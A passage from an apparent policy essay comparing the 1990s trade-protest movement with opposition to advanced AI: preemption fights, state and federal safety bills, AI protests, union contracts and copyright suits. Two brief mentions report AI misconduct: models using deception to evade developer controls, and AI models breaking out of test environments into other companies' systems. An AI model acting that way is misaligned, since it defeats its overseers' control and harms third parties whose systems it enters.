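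Much of the opposition to the provision came from state officials. Forty attorneys general of both parties signed a letter of protest, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Unions, child safety advocates, musicians and safety activists also lobbied against it, but the state officials had access to senators that unions and safety activists lacked, and they were defending their own powers. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four Republican senators could remove the provision if every Democrat joined them.

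The 99–1 vote on July 1 to strike the moratorium makes the opposition look broader than it was. After Marsha Blackburn abandoned her compromise, the moratorium's backers could see that they would lose, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Many of the 99 still wanted some kind of preemption.

Within five months, Republicans were again circulating language to block states from enforcing AI laws, this time hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congressional leaders left it out in early December. Days later, Trump signed his executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The states' laws stayed in force because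 an executive order cannot itself override a state law.

The next attempt had Democratic support. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

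Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safety rules, had begun running ads in Massachusetts against Trahan's position a few days earlier. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also lists labor unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents.

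The draft would have replaced state safety rules with similar federal ones, but the differences mattered to safety activists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" was broader than the state laws' because it did not require actual harm. But the definition left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

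Each new version then preempted less state law. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law on only three functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported both versions, credited the improvement to researchers, experts and advocates. In November Trahan released a revised version that would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte did not formally join it.

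Officials in this case had opened the drafting to critics, whereas the trade officials had shut them out. The sponsors needed Democratic votes and could change the text to get them, because an ordinary bill can be amended. The opponents' campaign was one of several pressures on Trahan. Between her June draft and her November revision, AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and Democrats won the midterm elections, so nobody can separate the effect of the advertisements from the effect of those events.

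### State laws in California and New York

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Safety groups and SAG-AFTRA supported it, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended rules based mostly on transparency.

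SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, followed that advice. Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that had also worked on SB 1047, co-sponsored the bill, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans, whistleblower protection and plan for public computing power, but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a business with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

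New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest parts after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and when she signed the bill that December, she obtained an agreement to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. By June 2026, Illinois also had a safety law for the most advanced models.

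Unions did worse in Sacramento than safety activists. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a California Labor Federation bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. SB 7 applied to a great many employers, while SB 53 applied to a handful of companies, one of which supported it. Labor measures also did worse in Congress. The June 2026 draft included measures on AI's effects on the workforce, but the July version kept only transparency, audits, incident reporting, emergency powers and preemption.

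### The federal proposals

None of the federal safety bills has passed either chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators of both parties had other proposals, including a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Senators did not expect any of them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

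By December the discussion had narrowed to three proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
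| Stage on December 4, 2026 | Revised version of the July bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety requirement | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Government standards, which models must meet |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what safety activists want. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. It includes neither a freeze nor the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders proposes, but a regulator that used the limits on capability growth aggressively could produce something similar to a freeze.

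The sponsors have completely changed how they treat the states since the moratorium. In a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy promised that Utah could write its own safeguards. Although the proposals are mainly about safety, this matters to unions, which have won more from state governments than from Congress.

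All the bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump keeps his veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as opposed to regulation, but by December a White House task force had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. He may accept some rules, but he may also see less need for a law when he can impose rules himself. A later president could drop rules imposed that way just as easily.

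### How long each win took

The useful measure for a blocked bill is the time from its proposal to its defeat. For a new policy, it is the lag before its adoption, counted from the spring of 1991 for trade and from the pause letter of March 2023 for AI.

| Win | Type | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton withdraws fast track, November 1997 | Block | 2 months |
| House defeats fast track, September 1998 | Block | 3 months |
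| Senate strikes AI moratorium, July 2025 | Block | Less than 2 months |
| Leaders leave preemption out of defense bill, December 2025 | Block | About 1 month |
| Congress approves NAFTA with side agreements, November 1993 | New policy, weak | 2 years 8 months |
| Congress approves Jordan agreement with labor standards in its main text, September 2001 | New policy, one country | More than 10 years |
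| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | New policy, weak | 2 years 6 months |
| New York enacts RAISE Act, December 2025 | New policy, weak | 2 years 9 months |
| Federal law on advanced AI | None yet | More than 3 years 8 months |

Trade and AI opponents took about the same time to win their first weak concessions, but trade opponents took much longer to win stronger ones. Even the labor standards in the Jordan agreement were weaker than they appeared, because the Bush administration exchanged letters with Jordan saying that neither country expected to use trade sanctions to enforce them. The AI pause letter called for a regulator, outside audits and liability for harm, as well as a pause. Neither state law provides all of these, so the letter's main demands have yet to be met in full.

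Opponents can block a bill quickly, but they have to defeat it again each time it returns. The trade coalition beat fast track twice, then lost in 2002. Its earlier victories still gained it time. Presidents went without fast-track authority for eight years after it lapsed in 1994, and the agreement with Chile that Clinton had wanted in 1997 did not take effect until 2004. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws also gave states time to legislate. California passed SB 53 within three months of the vote, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within six. A moratorium would have discouraged both states or made their laws unenforceable.

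Blocking a bill helps most AI opponents less than it helped the trade coalition. A new trade agreement needs a vote in Congress, so defeating it keeps the old rules in place. Even so, the labor lawyer Lance Compa, whose argument Shoch repeats, warned that without an agreement economies would continue to integrate and nobody would be watching labor rights. AI companies can build more capable models without a vote. Stopping preemption protects the states' power to act but does not slow the companies down, so safety activists who want to slow them have to get a law passed.

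The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. If Trump signed it in June 2027, which would be fast for a bill of this size, those measures would take effect in December 2028, five years and nine months after the pause letter.

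## Street protest and direct action

Fast track had already failed twice in Congress when trade ministers from the WTO's 135 member countries met in Seattle on November 30, 1999. They hoped to open a new round of negotiations in which all members would bargain over farm subsidies, tariffs and other rules at once, but went home four days later without agreeing on what to negotiate. The protest was the largest ever held in the United States against a meeting of this kind, and many of the protesters concluded that they had stopped the WTO.

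### Four days in Seattle

The AFL-CIO had a permit for a rally and a march on the first day. The Direct Action Network, a loose alliance of activists trained in civil disobedience, planned to keep delegates from reaching the convention center. It divided the surrounding streets into sections and left each one to a few small groups, which decided for themselves how to block it.

Several hundred of these activists took over the main intersections early in the morning, while the streets were empty. Some chained themselves together so police could not quickly pull them apart. Students marched in from the north, and people from developing countries marched in from the south. Police used pepper spray, tear gas and stun grenades to clear a path for delegates, but Secretary of State Madeleine Albright could not leave her hotel. At noon officials canceled the opening ceremony.

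The union rally began at ten, and tens of thousands of people then marched toward downtown. The day's crowd was an estimated 40,000 or more. Marshals turned the march around before it reached the convention center, but some marchers ignored them and went on to the blockade. The blockade probably lasted as long as it did because these marchers joined it, since police could have cleared a few hundred activists from the corners by midday.

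About 200 people formed a black bloc, wearing black and moving as a group so that individuals were hard to identify, and smashed the windows of dozens of shops. They did not belong to the Direct Action Network, which had asked its participants not to damage property. Some previously peaceful protesters joined in the vandalism or threw bottles. The New York Times wrongly reported that protesters had thrown Molotov cocktails at police. It printed a correction two days later, but other accounts kept repeating the mistake.

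Mayor Paul Schell declared an emergency, imposed a curfew and closed about 50 blocks of downtown to protest. The governor sent two battalions of the National Guard. On Wednesday police jailed more than 500 people. That night they used tear gas in Capitol Hill, a residential neighborhood, on many people who had taken no part in the protests. The ministers met on Wednesday behind police lines, so the blockade seriously disrupted only one of the four days. The police chief resigned. The city later paid $250,000 to 157 people whom police had arrested without good evidence.

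### Did the protests stop the talks?

The ministers were far from an agreement when the conference began, so losing one day did not sink it. A week earlier, delegates admitted that they had failed to settle even the agenda. Pascal Lamy, the European Union's trade commissioner, warned before the opening that the conference might not be able to launch a round of trade talks.

The US and other large farm exporters wanted the EU to end its agricultural export subsidies. The EU and Japan answered that farming needed protection because it also served other purposes, such as preserving the countryside. The EU wanted new rules on investment and competition, but the US was much less interested in these. Japan wanted limits on anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs a country puts on imports it considers unfairly cheap, and the US did not want to discuss them.

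Many developing countries did not want a new round of trade talks until rich countries had kept their promises from the last one, especially the promise to admit more textiles from them. They also objected to the closed meetings of 20 to 40 ministers where the main bargaining took place, which left out most WTO members. The WTO decides by consensus, so the excluded members could block the result. African ministers announced during the conference that they would not join a consensus on texts they had not helped write, and Latin American and Caribbean ministers made a similar threat.

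The next two conferences allow a rough test of the protesters' claim. In Doha, in November 2001, ministers launched a round of trade talks with hardly any protesters nearby. This seems to support the claim, but negotiators had changed their offers by then, and the attacks of September 11 had made governments anxious to show unity. Odell (2009), in *Breaking Deadlocks in International Institutional Negotiations*, compared Seattle with Doha and attributed much of the difference to the delegations' strategies and the chairs' tactics. In Cancún in 2003, Mexican police kept protesters behind barriers miles from the venue. The talks still collapsed over farm subsidies and investment rules, so disputes between governments were enough to make a conference fail without a blockade.

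The ministers did lose time to the blockade. In its briefing on the final day, the WTO said they had made progress in several areas but had too little time left to finish a text that everyone could approve. The WTO had reason to prefer that explanation, since its members had just failed to agree. Another day would probably have narrowed some of the gaps, but ministers had failed to close the largest ones during months of preparation. The protests may also have made it easier for poorer countries to refuse. Reporters were already asking whether the WTO was undemocratic, so ministers who complained of being shut out had a ready audience.

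Unions contributed to the failure more clearly through their influence on Clinton. He wanted their support for Al Gore in the 2000 election, and in an interview that the Seattle Post-Intelligencer published during the conference, he said he would eventually favor trade sanctions to enforce labor standards. This seemed to confirm poorer countries' suspicion that such standards were a way to keep out their exports. The unions' electoral influence may have done more to prevent an agreement than the street blockades.

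On November 16, two weeks before the conference, Clinton made a concession by signing an executive order that committed the government to reviewing the environmental effects of trade agreements. Environmental groups had asked for such reviews since the NAFTA talks, and the coming protest gave him a good reason to announce them then.

### The later summits

Seattle's police had not expected a blockade on this scale, but the hosts of later meetings had time to prepare.

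| Meeting | Protesters | What happened to the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, Seattle, November 1999 | 40,000 or more | Lost most of the first day and ended without agreement |
| IMF and World Bank, Washington, April 2000 | 10,000 or more | Went ahead |
| IMF and World Bank, Prague, September 2000 | About 12,000 | Ended a day early |
| Summit of the Americas, Quebec City, April 2001 | Tens of thousands | Went ahead after a delayed opening |
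| Group of Eight, Genoa, July 2001 | 200,000 or more | Went ahead |

In Washington, police arrested hundreds of people the day before the main protest and bused delegates in before dawn. Canadian authorities built a fence several kilometers long around the center of Quebec City, and the leaders inside agreed to finish negotiating a hemisphere-wide free trade area by 2005. In Genoa, the Italian government closed off the city center, and a police officer shot and killed a 23-year-old protester, Carlo Giuliani. The crowd there was about five times the size of Seattle's, but it could not get near the meeting.

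Governments then moved their summits to hard-to-reach places. The WTO chose Qatar for its 2001 conference, and the Group of Eight met in 2002 at Kananaskis, a resort in the Canadian Rockies. Protest at summits also shrank after September 2001 for other reasons, but by then hosts had found a workable defense against blockades.

American trade policy changed little in the year after the Seattle protests. Congress approved the China trade bill and reduced tariffs on goods from Africa and the Caribbean. WTO members began negotiations on agriculture and services early in 2000, because an earlier agreement required them to. The Jordan trade agreement, which Clinton signed that October, went further toward meeting the protesters' demands, but unions had sought its labor standards for a decade, so the protests deserve only part of the credit.

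### What protest does to opinion and votes

The Seattle protests drew attention. DeLuca and Peeples (2002), in *From Public Sphere to Public Screen*, found that American network news coverage of the WTO conference rose from under 11 minutes an evening to 17 once the violence began, and that the reports covered the protesters' arguments as well as the broken windows. When the WTO met in Doha two years later, the four networks' evening news did not cover it. DeLuca and Peeples see this as evidence of how much coverage depends on violence, but the Doha meeting took place during the war in Afghanistan, which weakens the comparison. In Seattle, the vandalism also happened on the same day as the blockade, the union march and the tear gas, so no one can say how much of the airtime was due to each.

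Protests can draw attention without changing anyone's mind. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers 14 protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, the environment, women's rights and race. Gethin and Pons used Google searches, Twitter posts and frequent surveys to track the whole country before and after each movement began. They then tested whether opinions or votes changed more in places with many protests than in places with few.

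The protests produced a lot of online activity and almost no change in political attitudes or voting. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects. The one exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, which changed views on racial discrimination and increased the Democratic vote. Polls suggested that at least 15 million people took part, hundreds of times the number in Seattle. But the method can detect only fairly quick changes. It would miss a protest that led people to found an organization whose lobbying succeeded ten years later, or one that frightened a few legislators without persuading any voters.

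Wasow (2020) found larger effects in *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protests in the US from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. These protests led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and members of Congress talked about crime and order instead.

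Counties where people rioted differ from other counties in many ways, so Wasow used rain to isolate the effect of the riots. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some places. Rain in April should have no other effect on an election in November, so a difference in votes between wet and dry places probably comes from the riots. Wasow estimates that the riots moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The range is wide, but Hubert Humphrey lost the popular vote to Richard Nixon by less than one point, and Wasow estimates that he would probably have won the election without the riots.

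In the radical flank experiments, violence by one group made a moderate group slightly more popular. Wasow's result is better evidence about elections, since he measured how people voted months after real riots. It also suggests that in Seattle the tear gas probably helped the protesters' cause and the broken windows probably hurt it.

Protest can also matter by turning people who attend into regular activists. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Political Protests Matter?* using the April 15, 2009 rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. More people came where the weather was dry, and those places later had more local activism, more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress who voted more conservatively. These results may differ from Gethin and Pons's because the Tea Party's local groups went on to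 work in primaries and general elections.

### The size of AI protests

Two people came to the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, held in 2023 outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction. Far fewer have marched. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at a PauseAI rally on November 21 at around 1,000. On December 5 hundreds marched through central London with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads, and the campaign group Pull The Plug. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* had advertised the event as a major national demonstration and invited supporters to book buses to it.

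San Francisco, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, has seen more protests but no larger ones. On July 11, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). In September, about two dozen gathered outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). On November 19, the day Anthropic went public, around a hundred people stood in the rain outside its offices (AFP, *'We don’t want to die'*, 2026).

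Irreplaceable's October 20 walkout reached the most places of any AI protest. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies in 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen activists at OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at one college north of New York City. If those two rallies were typical, between 1,000 and 3,000 people took part nationwide. Larger crowds in New York or Los Angeles could raise that figure, but the 1999 Seattle protests probably drew more than ten times as many people.

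Unions account for much of the difference. Their members made up most of the crowd in Seattle, and the unions had leaders, buses and dues to pay for the trip. The nurses' union was the only union among Irreplaceable's partners. The walkout's signs suggest organizers are trying to reach more people. One in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the climate movement similarly connected distant dangers to immediate ones such as traffic pollution.

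The AI opposition is also young. The Seattle protests came more than eight years after the first lobbying against NAFTA, and the pause letter is less than four years old. At the same stage, in late 1994, the trade coalition was losing the vote on joining the WTO and had never drawn a crowd close to the size of Seattle's. Small marches in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that large ones will never come.

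### Hunger strikes and sit-ins

People who cannot draw a crowd can still protest through personal sacrifice. When Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, others joined the strike from London, as The SF Standard reported in *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). One of them, Michaël Trazzi, sat outside DeepMind and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same (Trazzi, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, 2025). Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, and neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

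Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November 2026. He wants the company to stop working on AI that improves itself and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He listed eight conditions, including a warning that "AI might kill everyone", and said he would stop if Anthropic met any one of them (TechSpot 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). When he was on his tenth day, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026) described a gap between how urgent safety activists think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The gap partly reflects judgments about tactics, since someone can fear extinction and still doubt that a hunger strike or a barricade would prevent it.

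In August 2026 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington. Police removed 13 of them after two hours, as Wilkins reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026). The office houses lobbyists, so the sit-in could interrupt some meetings but not work on AI.

### Why a summit can be blockaded and a model cannot

A trade conference needs thousands of specific people in one building on dates set months ahead. If protesters keep them out for a day, the conference cannot make up the lost time, and a canceled ceremony is visible worldwide.

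An AI company has no single event, like a trade summit, that protesters can stop with a blockade. Training a model takes weeks or months in data centers, often hundreds of miles from the company's offices, and engineers can supervise the work from home. Once the company finishes the model, it can run copies in many data centers, so a blockade at one might slow the service for some customers. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a blockade cannot stop people from using it.

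Competition makes it even harder for protesters to slow AI. Stopping one laboratory helps the others, whereas stopping the WTO halted negotiations for all its members. At a protest of about 150 people outside OpenAI on November 14, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would gain the lead, and if only the US did, China would. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reported that the protesters demanded a treaty between the US and China banning superintelligence. Trazzi organized the protest through his group Stop the AI Race, before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen.

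Five days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Right-wing opponents of trade agreements had used "globalist" as an insult for years, and Trump now applied it to the kind of agreement the protesters wanted.

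The demand for a treaty also rules out blockading meetings, the tactic that worked best in Seattle. Most of the trade protesters were content to see a negotiation fail or a trade bill defeated, but AI safety activists need governments to meet and agree. Blockading one of the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023 would delay the kind of talks that might produce a treaty, while companies continued developing AI.

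Data centers are easier to obstruct because a company has to build each one in a particular place. The largest protests have been about such sites. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines had protested against a planned manufacturing and data hub, part of an American-led program to secure the supply of AI technology. The hub would cover about 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million liters of water a day. Farmers, students and activists say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous people, and more than 70 organizations have formed a network against it.

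Protesters who object to a site can also ask the local government to refuse it, and a refusal lasts longer than a blockade of the gates. San Francisco and Oakland passed temporary bans on new data centers in October 2026, and Oakland has extended its ban through October 2027.

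## Campaigns for one specific demand

A city council can refuse a data center on its own, but a treaty on superintelligence needs several governments to agree. Parts of the trade movement gained a similar advantage when they set aside their general complaint about globalization and made one specific demand of one body.

A company or government facing a demand weighs what it would lose by agreeing against what it would lose by refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike costs a film studio $10 million a week and the union's clause on AI would cost it $5 million a year. The studio saves money by agreeing within days. If the union demanded an end to all automation, the studio could not estimate the cost and would probably hold out. A narrow demand also makes it hard for the studio to claim that the decision belongs to someone else, and the strikers can easily tell whether they have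 won.

But campaigners tend to choose narrow demands that look winnable, and the other side was about to meet some of those demands anyway. Each win therefore needs to be checked against the strongest alternative explanation.

### The investment agreement, 1997 to 1998

In May 1995 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. It would have given foreign investors in all member countries protections like those in NAFTA, including the right to take a government to arbitration. It would also have required governments to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic firms, a rule called "national treatment". *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Jackson 1999) reports that critics feared states and cities would no longer be able to favor companies with good labor or environmental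 records, and that investors could challenge even a zoning change as a seizure of property.

Activists obtained a draft of the OECD's Multilateral Agreement on Investment in early 1997 and posted it online. They asked governments to drop the agreement, and used email and websites to coordinate pressure on legislators in Canada, the United States and France. In April 1998 ministers paused the talks for six months. Lionel Jospin, the French prime minister, withdrew France from the talks that October after commissioning a report on the agreement, and on December 3 the OECD announced that negotiations had ended.

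The best rival explanation is that the governments could not agree among themselves. They missed their first deadline in the spring of 1997, when the campaign had barely begun. The United States wanted few exceptions, while European governments wanted to exempt whole sectors. Canada and France wanted to protect their film, music and publishing industries. Europeans and Canadians also objected to an American law, the Helms-Burton Act, that punished foreign companies for using property Cuba had confiscated from Americans. A report by the Congressional Research Service shows that American negotiators were unwilling to sign the draft even before the April 1998 meeting.

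Henderson (1999), who had headed the OECD's economics department and favored the agreement, connects the two explanations in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. As the exceptions multiplied, officials and businesses lost interest in a text that would change little. Meanwhile, the opposition alarmed political leaders who had hardly noticed the talks. Henderson denies the critics' charge that governments kept the negotiations secret, but he concedes that almost nobody argued publicly for the agreement.

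Some of the disagreements were narrowing when the talks ended. The United States and the European Union announced a compromise on Helms-Burton in May 1998, weeks after the pause began. In *Requiem pour l'AMI*, Etienne (2015) interprets the findings of Jospin's own report as showing that a deal was within reach, which would make the French withdrawal a political choice. Jospin governed with Communists and Greens who opposed the agreement. Without the campaign, the negotiators would probably have reached a weak agreement or delayed for a long time. The campaign made it easier for France to withdraw.

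Rugman, in *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, accuses the Council of Canadians, a nationalist group that led much of the opposition, of spreading half-truths, but still thinks nongovernmental organizations defeated the agreement. Laxer (2003), who sympathizes with the opposition, agrees in *The Defeat of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment* and adds that the campaign's leaders went on to help organize the Seattle protests.

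Such rules still spread after the victory. Henderson predicted that governments would keep opening their economies to foreign investors through other agreements, and over the next decade they signed hundreds more bilateral investment treaties.

### Debt relief, 1996 to 2005

Jubilee 2000 began in Britain in 1996, mainly among churches and aid charities. It asked rich governments and international lenders to cancel the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000. The name refers to the biblical jubilee, a year in which creditors forgave debts. The largest creditor governments met every year as the Group of Eight, so the campaign could press them at each summit.

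In May 1998 about 70,000 people formed a human chain through Birmingham, England, during that year's summit. They did not try to stop it, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, met their representatives. A year later in Cologne, the leaders of the main creditor countries promised much deeper debt relief, which they valued at up to $100 billion. In the fall of 2000 Congress approved money for the American share, with support from the left and from conservative Christians such as the television preacher Pat Robertson. At the 2005 summit in Gleneagles, Scotland, the leaders agreed to cancel everything that qualifying countries owed to the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Bank's fund for poor countries. For the first 18 countries this came to about $40 billion. Counting from 1996, the Cologne promise took three years and the Gleneagles one took nine.

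Jubilee 2000 probably made debt relief larger and faster, though some relief was already coming. The IMF and World Bank had started a debt relief scheme in 1996, before the campaign had much of a following, but it had helped only a handful of countries by mid-1999, when the leaders rewrote its terms. Skeptics can answer that creditors only gave up loans they never expected to be repaid. The US government valued many of these loans at roughly a tenth of their face value.

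### AIDS medicines and the Doha declaration

At the end of the 1990s, HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year in rich countries. WTO rules required members to grant 20-year patents, although a government could sometimes license another manufacturer without the patent holder's consent. South Africa passed a law in 1997 that let it import cheaper versions of medicines. Drug companies sued to overturn it, and the Clinton administration pressed South Africa to change it.

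Activists demanded that the companies drop the suit, that Washington stop pressing poor countries, and that the WTO confirm those countries' right to use generic drugs. In December 1998 South Africans founded the Treatment Action Campaign, which marched and went to court. American activists heckled Al Gore when he opened his presidential campaign in June 1999, and within months the administration relented. In February 2001 an Indian manufacturer, Cipla, offered the drugs for $350 a year, which let people compare the companies' price with the cost of production. The companies abandoned their suit that April. In November, just under three years after the Treatment Action Campaign was founded, WTO ministers meeting at Doha declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

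The rest took much longer. Countries without drug factories gained little from the right to license a generic, because WTO rules required drugs made under such a license to be sold mainly in the country that issued it. The ministers at Doha ordered a solution by the end of 2002. Governments agreed on a temporary one in August 2003, and the permanent amendment took effect in January 2017. By then Rwanda was the only country that had imported medicine under the new system. Most patients in poor countries got cheap drugs in simpler ways. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its companies could make generics, and foreign donors paid for large orders.

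Two other factors helped at Doha. Letters containing anthrax had killed Americans that fall, and the US government had threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic to get it more cheaply, so it was in a poor position to criticize South Africa. Rich countries also badly wanted a new trade round after Seattle, which gave poor countries bargaining power. Both factors help explain the timing of the declaration, but neither explains why the companies dropped their lawsuit seven months earlier.

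### Contracts that limit AI

Hollywood's writers struck for less than five months, from May to September 2023, and its actors struck from July to November. The writers' contract bars studios from treating AI as an author or requiring writers to use it, and it requires studios to disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. Actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves and to be paid for any they allow.

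Las Vegas hotel workers followed in November 2023, winning advance notice of new technology and severance of $2,000 for each year of service if it eliminates their jobs. Video game actors struck in July 2024, mainly over AI, and a year later approved a contract that requires their consent for digital copies and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. The video game companies held out much longer than the film studios, whose AI terms came as part of a larger settlement over pay.

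The studios also had a reason to accept the writers' terms. The US Copyright Office had said in March 2023 that it would not register material a machine produced by itself, so a studio that let AI write its scripts risked weaker rights to its films. The software was a poor substitute for a professional screenwriter in 2023, so the studios gave up little by accepting the clauses. As the software improves, the clauses should become more valuable to writers, and the studios should have more reason to fight them at each contract renewal.

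*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which compiles 43 disputes over AI systems, still counts the Hollywood fight as unfinished. It notes that Equity, the British actors' union, began balloting its members over digital scanning in December 2025. Contract terms also protect only workers with a union, and about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to one.

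### Copyright in court and in Parliament

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. His ruling did not extend fair use to the roughly seven million pirated copies the company had collected. Thirteen months after the authors sued, Anthropic agreed to settle the case by paying at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and destroying the pirated files.

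The authors won the settlement mostly because Anthropic had pirated their books. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so half a million books could in theory have cost Anthropic $75 billion. A company that buys its books would not face that threat under Alsup's ruling, though other judges need not follow it. The settlement was a large sum for the authors but less than 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation that month.

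Record companies sued Suno and Udio, two makers of AI music software, in June 2024 and used the suits to become their business partners. By November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both. Each settlement included a license for future products.

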